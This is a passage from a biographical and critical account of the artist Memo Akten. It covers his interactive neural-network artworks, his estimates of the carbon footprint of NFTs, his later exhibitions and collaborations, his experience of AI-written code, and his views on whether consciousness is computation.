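Akten could also play the system by changing the training itself. He assigned faders to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network's numbers, and to momentum, which carries part of the previous movement into the next. With both set high, the network overshoots the right answer and swings back, and the picture flashes between opposing colours. He learned to hold it on the edge of stability, where a wave of the arm could make it chaotic, and to bring it back by limiting the size of the updates. Adam, a training method that adjusts its own step sizes, converged fastest and was the most stable. But the simplest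 method, stochastic gradient descent, was the easiest to play because its response to the faders was easier to learn.

Akten had built the software to study how networks train, and its potential as an instrument surprised him. He could make pictures with it that he hadn't known were possible. But the system offered little choice of subject, since it learned only from what the camera had just captured, and the faders controlled quantities meaningful mainly to specialists. In *Technical Art Direction & Collaborations*, he concedes that the system's novelties are hard to describe to people unfamiliar with deep learning.

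### "Learning to See"

Akten's next system replaced the blank network with networks he had already trained, each on thousands of photographs of one subject: waves, fire, clouds, flowers or deep space. He chose these subjects to represent the classical elements. In "Learning to See" (2017), a person moves ordinary objects under a camera, and the software redraws the scene as the chosen subject. A crumpled cloth, for example, becomes a breaking wave or a bank of cloud.

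The system builds on pix2pix, a method for turning one kind of picture into another. Pix2pix trains a generator to make images while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. It normally needs matched pairs, such as an outline and a photograph of the same handbag, but nobody has matched pairs of cloths and waves. In *Learning to See*, Akten, Fiebrink and Grierson (2020) instead made each pair from a single wave photograph. They took a random crop, removed its colour, shrank it to a twenty-fourth of its size and enlarged it again, which left a grey blur, and they varied the brightness and contrast at random. They then trained the network to recover the original photograph from the blur.

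During a performance, the software blurs the camera image in the same way. A blurred cloth looks much like a blurred wave, so the network fills in the detail of a wave, adding foam around dark shapes as if they were rocks. The result resembles Leon Gatys's style transfer, but Akten insisted in his caption for Artnome that it was not style transfer. Gatys's original method used a single style image and was too slow for live use, while Akten's networks drew on detail from thousands of photographs.

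Faders control how the software prepares the camera image before the network receives it, so a person can understand their effects. Changing the brightness of the prepared image also changes what the resulting picture shows. With the deep-space network, the darkest areas become distant galaxies, and glowing clouds of gas appear as the performer raises the brightness. Inverting the prepared image swaps its light and dark regions, so foam becomes water and flames become embers. The system produced images of 512 by 512 pixels at about 15 frames a second. A newer version of pix2pix could make larger pictures but ran at only 5 frames a second at the same size, so Akten kept the older one.

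Of the five studies, this one comes closest to what Akten set out to build. The Barbican in London showed the installation in 2019. Visitors could start using its table of cloths and cut cables without instruction, but nobody could tell the software to turn a particular object into a particular thing. Akten discovered by accident that a headphone earpiece on a cloth became the centre of a flower, and then used the effect deliberately. That fits his definition of predictability, which allows for learning through play, but it means a performer can predict only what they have already tried.

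He also meant the work as a comment on bias. Networks with the same design produce completely different images from the same cloth because they trained on different photographs. "It can see only what it already knows, just like us," he wrote in the same caption. The first half describes the system well, but the comparison with people is looser, since a visitor can recognise both the wave on the screen and the cloth on the table, while the network has no way to detect its errors. Akten's best example is the Hubble telescope, which transmits numbers that people assemble and colour, so the deep-space network reproduces a human idea of what space looks like.

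### "Deep Meditations"

The remaining study did not involve live performance. Akten wanted to make long films by moving through a model's latent space, with control over the story and its timing. Most such films at the time moved through the space at random. His main model had been trained on more than 100,000 unlabelled pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with tags ranging from "bacteria" and "nebula" to "god", and it made each image from a list of 512 numbers.

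Nobody can edit lists of 512 numbers by eye. Akten, Fiebrink and Grierson (2020), in *Deep Meditations*, borrowed a solution from film production, where editors often cut a lightweight copy and then apply the same cuts to the full-quality footage:

1. The software takes many random points in latent space and saves two matching files, a video of the images and a table of the number lists behind them.
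2. The artist opens the video in Kdenlive, an ordinary free editing program, and deletes bad images, thins out the flowers, which are too common, and duplicates the bacteria, which are too rare.
3. A script reads the editing project and makes the same cuts in the table.
4. The software generates hundreds of short journeys between the surviving points, and the artist picks out the promising ones.
5. The artist arranges chosen images on a timeline, to music if necessary. The script converts them into points again, and the software calculates the frames in between.

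The last calculation is harder than it seems because a straight line between two points in 512 dimensions leaves the region where the model was trained. Each of a point's 512 coordinates is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, so its square averages 1. The squared distance from the centre is the sum of these squares, so it averages 512, and a typical point lies about √512 ≈ 22.6 from the centre. Nearly all points lie within about two units of that distance, in a thin shell.

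The midpoint of two such points lies closer to the centre. Averaging two independent draws halves the average squared coordinate to 0.5, so the midpoint's squared distance from the centre is about 256 and its distance is about 16. Random sampling would practically never produce a point that close. Halfway through a smooth transition between two good images, the model may therefore receive a kind of input it never received in training, and the picture can deteriorate.

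Following the curve of the shell avoids this, but it makes the film lurch at each chosen image, where the direction suddenly changes. Slowing down near each image brings the film to a halt there. Akten instead simulated a particle on damped springs. One spring holds it near the shell and another pulls it towards the next destination, so it swings smoothly between destinations.

Even a path that stays on the shell can pass through unexpected images. The shortest route from a mountain to a flower, for example, might pass through buildings or a dog. There is no formula for deciding whether that suits the story, so the artist watches the journey and, if necessary, adds another image to divert it. The method gives the artist strong control over sequence and timing, but much less over what appears between the chosen images. Akten used it for an hour-long film, "Deep Meditations: A brief history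 of almost everything in 60 minutes", and for "Morphosis", a piece for the electronic musician Max Cooper's 2019 show at the Barbican.

### "Ultrachunk" and other people's hands

Akten also worked with the composer and vocalist Jennifer Walshe. Their conversations had prompted him to add hand tracking to his text system. They imagined a performance in which a synthetic voice read the text aloud while Walshe changed its style by moving her arms, with no screen to watch. For "Ultrachunk" (2018), Walshe spent a year recording her vocal improvisations on video. Akten trained a system on the recordings to generate a voice and a face resembling hers, and she improvised with it live on stage.

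Akten has presented "Ultrachunk" as among the first works of its kind. Musicians had improvised with computer partners since at least the 1980s, so the claim depends largely on how narrowly one defines that kind. The newer element was a neural network that generated both the sound and image of a performer during the performance.

Walshe, an expert performer, succeeded with the piece, but she had helped to make it, so this was not an independent test. The thesis includes no independent test of any system. Akten states that "we do not conduct user studies" and does not claim that his interfaces would suit other people. He judged the systems by whether they added control where there had been none, whether he could use them to make work that carried his intent and signature, and how the public and other practitioners responded. He preferred developing five prototypes to refining and testing one.

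He therefore argues for his three conditions without measuring them. He calls such qualities very difficult to quantify, which is true of expression but less true of predictability. A researcher could test predictability by asking newcomers to say what a fader will do before they move it, or to reproduce a target image, and seeing whether they improve with practice. Akten's remark that some Barbican visitors left after a few seconds while others spent many minutes arranging a bouquet shows that the installation could hold attention, but not how many visitors got the flowers they wanted.

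Better evidence comes from artists who took up the approach. The roboticist Patrick Tresset trained a similar system on drawings by his robots, citing Akten's work as inspiration, and the architect Erik Swahn used wooden blocks to generate building plans. Because both built or trained their own versions, their work shows that the idea was useful to others, but not that Akten's particular controls were. The thesis also received academic recognition. Akten reports in *Invited essays, book chapters and forewords* that the journal *Leonardo* published the thesis abstract among its highest-rated of 2021.

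Real-time control has since become technically easier. In 2025 the company Decart released MirageLSD, which redraws live video to match a typed description at about 24 frames a second, without a separate network trained for each subject, such as waves or flowers. The same year Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which generates a scene at a similar rate while a user moves through it. A typed description can change the subject far more freely than Akten's five networks could, but the model fills in most of the details, which his performers shaped with a cloth and a fader.

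## Professor at UC San Diego: art, research and public argument, from 2020

Akten was appointed to the Visual Arts department of UC San Diego in 2020, according to his website. The Ullens Foundation, which owns a version of "Deep Meditations", described him as newly appointed while he was still waiting for the oral examination on his thesis, which supports that date. He reached California later. In January 2024, he told UC San Diego that he had spent part of the pandemic in a Turkish fishing village while his US visa application was on hold, and that he had arrived at the university "quite recently".

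He is an assistant professor, according to every university source. UC San Diego used that title in January 2024, and the School of Arts and Humanities' *Moments Newsletter* used it in about autumn 2025. The department's page still gave it in March 2026, though the biography there is years out of date and says he is still working towards his PhD. Bauman gave the same rank in July 2026. Some online accounts call him an associate professor, but none of these sources supports that.

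Akten teaches computational art, artificial intelligence, extended reality and computer graphics, according to Kate Vass Galerie, which has exhibited his work. He told Bauman that he opens courses on virtual reality and on the history of art and technology with Werner Herzog's film about the prehistoric paintings in the Chauvet cave. The painters used the rock's contours and moving firelight to animate their animals, which Akten regards as projection mapping. His research concerns art, AI and human consciousness. In 2024 he received a Hellman Fellowship, an award for junior faculty.

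### The carbon footprint of an NFT

Akten often flew to festivals and talks and wanted to reduce the emissions from his travel. Selling work online seemed like an alternative, but he could find no figures for its effect on the climate, as he recalled in Abandon Normal Devices' *The Networked Condition* (2022).

The works on sale were NFTs, or non-fungible tokens. An NFT records who owns something, such as a digital picture, as a unique entry in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Most artists used the Ethereum blockchain, which then relied on proof of work. Computers called miners raced to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the winner added the next block of transactions and collected new currency and fees. The trial and error used a great deal of electricity.

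"Gas" measures the computing an Ethereum transaction requires. In December 2020, Akten analysed tens of thousands of transactions on SuperRare, an NFT marketplace. On average, minting (creating) an NFT took about 260,000 units of gas, selling it 160,000 and bidding on it 75,000. The Block's *What is the carbon footprint of an NFT?* (2021) printed these figures as 260, 160 and 75 Gwei, but Gwei is a unit of price, and the numbers make sense only as thousands of units of gas.

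Akten's method divides the network's energy among transactions in proportion to their gas:

energy of a transaction = energy of the network × (its gas ÷ gas of all transactions)

CO₂ of a transaction = its energy × CO₂ per kilowatt-hour

Akten estimated that a sale used 87 kilowatt-hours and emitted 51 kg of CO₂, according to Finestre sull'Arte's *The very heavy environmental costs of crypto art*. That implies about 0.59 kg per kilowatt-hour. Kyle McDonald, an artist and programmer who tested the method, reduced it to a fixed rate of 0.29 grams of CO₂ per unit of gas. At that rate, minting a work and selling it once, which takes 420,000 units of gas, emits about 122 kg. This fits Akten's guide to greener NFTs, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *eco-nft*. He wrote that emissions started at around 100 kg for a single work, the equivalent of a one-hour flight, and exceeded 10 tonnes for an edition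 of 100. His average for a single work was higher, at 211 kg, because it included bids and resales.

Nobody could meter the miners, so even the network's energy use had to be estimated. Alex de Vries, who runs the website Digiconomist, estimated miners' earnings and the share they spent on electricity, then divided that spending by the price of a kilowatt-hour. In June 2021 his total was about 50 terawatt-hours a year. McDonald's later chart, which LACMA reproduced, peaks at about 27 terawatt-hours and 8 million tonnes of CO₂ a year. McDonald's totals work out at about 0.3 kg of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, half the rate in Akten's figure for a sale, which suggests that Akten's conversion from energy to carbon was too high. But Akten's energy figures may have been too low. When McDonald compared thirteen models in 2021, their estimates of electricity per transaction ranged from half of Akten's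 to five times as much. Akten said that his figure was "not accurate" but roughly right, and McDonald's results support its order of magnitude.

Akten began sharing his findings in September 2020. Most people ignored them, but the French artist Joanie Lemercier did not. Lemercier reports in *The problem of CryptoArt* that his release of 53 copies emitted about 80 kg each, or some 4.2 tonnes in all. Akten wrote that the release used more electricity in ten seconds than Lemercier's studio had in a year and a half. In a New York Times report, which Artdaily republished as *NFTs are selling for millions. Are they warming the planet, too?*, Lemercier put the figure at two years. Akten says in Estorick and Jochim's *Episode V. Toward a New Ecology of Crypto Art* (2021) that another artist's sales emitted more than 100 tonnes. The average person in Europe or the United States accounts for roughly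 10 tonnes a year.

To get more attention, Akten published an article, "The Unreasonable Ecological Cost of #CryptoArt", and a website, cryptoart.wtf, where anyone could look up the footprint of an NFT. Coverage peaked in March 2021, when Christie's sold an NFT by the artist Beeple for $69 million. The World Economic Forum (2021) told readers that many works used about as much electricity as a European does over weeks or months. But McDonald told CoinDesk (2022) that people also used the site to shame individual artists. Akten closed the calculator in March 2021, saying it had become "a tool for abuse and harassment". He later said he had not known how many people already disliked NFTs for other reasons.

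Defenders of the market objected that a miner uses the same electricity for an empty block as for a full one, so a single sale uses no extra electricity. SuperRare compared Ethereum to a train that runs at a fixed speed however many seats are taken, according to Hyperallergic's *As NFT Sells for $69M, Artists Question Environmental Impact of Blockchain*. Akten replied that an aeroplane also burns about as much fuel without any one passenger, yet people accept that a seat has a footprint. Demand for seats leads airlines to fly more planes, and demand for block space might lead miners to switch on older, less efficient machines.

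Akten's reply justifies giving each sale a share of the total, but cancelling one sale wouldn't save that amount. He accepted this, and said the point of minting less was to send a signal to businesses and other people. The comparison with flying is also imperfect, because miners earned newly created currency as well as fees and would have kept mining for it if art sales had stopped. McDonald thought there was no purely technical way to divide responsibility. He preferred to allocate emissions by the fees people paid, and he worried that calculators shifted blame away from the miners.

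In the same collection by Estorick and Jochim, Jason Bailey, the founder of Artnome and a friend of Akten's, argued instead that a market open to artists whom galleries had shut out justified some short-term waste, since Ethereum's planned change to proof of stake would cut its energy use by 99 per cent. Akten answered that the change had been planned since 2014, and that hoping to solve the problem "in a year or two" was no reason to refuse to discuss present emissions.

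Ethereum switched to proof of stake in September 2022, about nineteen months later. Under this system, the network chooses who adds the next block from among owners who have locked up currency as a deposit, so there is no race. Electricity use fell by more than 99 per cent, as Bailey had predicted, so Akten's figures now describe only how Ethereum worked before the switch. A cut of 99 per cent would reduce the 122 kg for minting and selling a work to about 1.2 kg. Tian (2023), in *Post-Merge Carbon Footprint Analysis and Sustainability in the NFT Art Market*, still expected significant emissions from the trade, but at 1.2 kg per work that would take an enormous number of sales.

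### "Distributed Consciousness"

Akten had never opposed NFTs as such. He moved to Tezos, a blockchain that already used proof of stake, although he estimated artists earned at least ten times more on Ethereum. In October 2021 he released "Distributed Consciousness" there as 256 pictures of octopus-like "Tentacular Critters", 16 a day for 16 days. He made them with his own AI software, before tools such as Midjourney were available.

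A month later he revealed that every picture contained a hidden verse. The verses, generated by OpenAI's language model GPT-3, form a manifesto on consciousness, death, technology and ecology that takes almost two hours to read aloud. In an essay on the work, Akten (2023) writes that the verses lie among the pixels, where code can read them but people can't see them. He doesn't give the method, but a common one is to change each colour value by at most one, say from 200 to 201, and to read odd values as 1 and even values as 0. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels could easily hold a verse this way, since its 786,432 colour values have room for about 98,000 characters.

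The idea came to Akten while he was snorkelling in Turkey and an octopus near the surface flashed intense colours at him. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, with a tenth of them in its central brain and more than 40 million in each arm. An arm can act without instructions from the brain. Akten connects this to blockchains, where every computer holds a full copy of the data and can work alone, and to the body, where nearly every cell carries the full genetic code.

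The comparison is loose, because computers on a blockchain repeat the same calculations to agree on one result, while cells specialise and an octopus's arms can do different things at once. But all three lack a single controlling centre. Akten uses this to argue that humans may not be the only beings with intelligence, creativity or even consciousness, and that dividing "Man" from "Nature" has helped people justify destroying the natural world.

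He also returned to an older proposal, that consciousness is evolution's way of dealing with big data. He argued that animals with eyes took in more than their nerves could process, so those with a simplified model of the world had an advantage. Some animals then began to model themselves and others as individuals with goals. "Your consciousness is my interface to you," he wrote. Akten dates his first article on this to 2014, but his website lists it under 10 January 2015.

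ACMI, the museum of screen culture in Melbourne, gave the work a solo exhibition from June 2023, with a 22-minute version of the manifesto. Fed Square's *Memo Akten Distributed Consciousness at ACMI* describes an eight-channel video installation and gives the closing date as 31 July 2024. That is about six weeks later than the date first announced in Beat's *ACMI's free new AI exhibition features 'beautiful tentacular creatures'*. UC San Diego's Gallery QI also showed the work in early 2024.

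### Generative AI as a medium

In the month the ACMI exhibition opened, *Science* published "Art and the Science of Generative AI" by Ziv Epstein, Aaron Hertzmann and colleagues. The reference on memo.tv lists Akten third, and the names after the first two are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't indicate his contribution.

The paper mainly argues that generative AI is a new artistic medium, not the end of art. It compares generative AI to photography, which some nineteenth-century artists feared. Photography freed painters from having to depict things realistically and helped bring about modern art, but it also took over most of the portrait trade. On this evidence, a new medium can enrich art and still put many artists out of work. The paper therefore calls for research on aesthetics and culture, ownership and credit, creative work, and the wider media.

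They also warn that the term "artificial intelligence" can suggest that a system has intentions of its own. People may then give too little credit to those whose work went into the system and hold its developers less responsible. Akten had made a similar complaint about the publicity for Google's DeepDream auction in 2016.

### "Boundaries" and Superradiance

Much of Akten's recent work is with Katie Peyton Hofstadter, an artist and writer. "Boundaries", with music by Rutger Zuydervelt, was shown in the church of Santa Maria della Visitazione in Venice during the 2024 Biennale. The Vanhaerents Art Collection in Belgium commissioned and owns the piece. Akten lists it as a solo exhibition, but Bauman's interview credits Hofstadter as co-author. The imagery moves between the microscopic and the cosmic, according to My Art Guides.

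Akten and Katie Hofstadter began Superradiance, which is both an artwork and a research lab, in 2024. In physics, superradiance occurs when atoms emit light in step and therefore far more brightly than they would separately. The artwork relates human dance to movement in nature. Akten links it to embodied simulation, the theory that people understand another's movement partly by rehearsing it in their own brain and body. It continues his long interest in dance and has been shown at venues including the Birch Aquarium in La Jolla, the London Film Festival and the Taikang Art Museum in Beijing. Pioneer Works' *Memo Akten & Katie Hofstadter* records a joint residency, and in March 2025 the two published an essay, "Externalizing Imagination", in the online magazine *Right Click Save*.

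Akten told Bauman that the project follows the Gaia view, in which the Earth is a living system and people are extensions of it. He traces this view to indigenous traditions and to the work of James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis in the 1970s. He distinguishes it from panpsychism, the claim that consciousness is a basic layer of reality. He interprets Gaia as a worldview, so he doesn't have to show that the planet has experiences.

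### Code he cannot edit

Akten has used AI to write code since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. At first he asked for one function at a time and read every line. He thought the tools became really good in November 2025, when Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code began using the model Opus 4.5. More recently he tried "vibe coding", which means describing a program and letting the AI write it without checking each line. He chose an app where mistakes would not matter much and gave the AI strict instructions about the app's architecture.

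The results horrified him. The program appeared to work, but when he opened the code to change something, he couldn't. He compared the code to bytecode, the low-level instructions that a computer produces from a Python program and that people rarely edit by hand. He could only change his specification and ask again, and he worried that companies might be selling software made this way.

Programmers can ignore bytecode because the program that produces it follows fixed rules and almost never makes a mistake. An AI model isn't that reliable, so someone may need to read the code it writes, and Akten found that he couldn't work with it. In the terms of his thesis, he could express his intent but had lost much of his ability to predict the result or take responsibility for it. His experience with one unimportant app explains his alarm, but it isn't enough evidence to judge AI-written software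 in general.

Akten has called writing code his poetry, but he told Bauman that he doesn't mind giving it up. He enjoys the design, which he compares to an elegant theory in physics that explains a great deal with very little, and has no fondness for semicolons and brackets. He objects that vibe coding produces bad design, an objection that would no longer hold if the tools produced good design.

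### Whether experience is computation

Akten also told Bauman that he had given up computational functionalism after holding it for decades. This is the view that a mind consists of the right computation, whatever carries it out. If it is correct, a suitable program would be conscious whether it ran on silicon, on valves or, very slowly, on paper.

Akten still thinks that self-consciousness, the model of oneself as an agent in the world, is largely computational, so he keeps much of his earlier idea about evolution and big data. But he no longer believes this of qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. He thinks they are a physical process.

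Akten compares consciousness to photosynthesis. "You can't program photosynthesis and create sugar," he said. A computer can simulate every reaction in a leaf without producing any sugar. An engineer who understood the chemistry might build an artificial leaf that did make sugar, and Akten thinks people might likewise build a conscious machine one day, once they know which physical process matters. The philosopher John Searle used photosynthesis to make much the same argument in 1980.

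Functionalists usually reply that the example assumes what it is meant to prove. A description of sugar can't replace sugar, because sugar is a substance, but a simulated calculator really does add. If experience is more like addition than like sugar, the right program would have it. David Chalmers defended this view in the 1990s with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons, one by one, with chips that send exactly the same signals, so the person's behaviour never changes. If experience depended on the biological material, it would have to fade or vanish while the person went on sincerely reporting vivid colours, which Chalmers found very hard to believe.

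Akten could answer that this would happen, because the chips would copy the signals without the physical process that produces experience. But he attributes the model of the self to computation, and that model presumably produces a person's reports about their experiences. A purely computational copy of him would then insist, in the same words as Akten, that its qualia were not software, and he would have to say that it was wrong.
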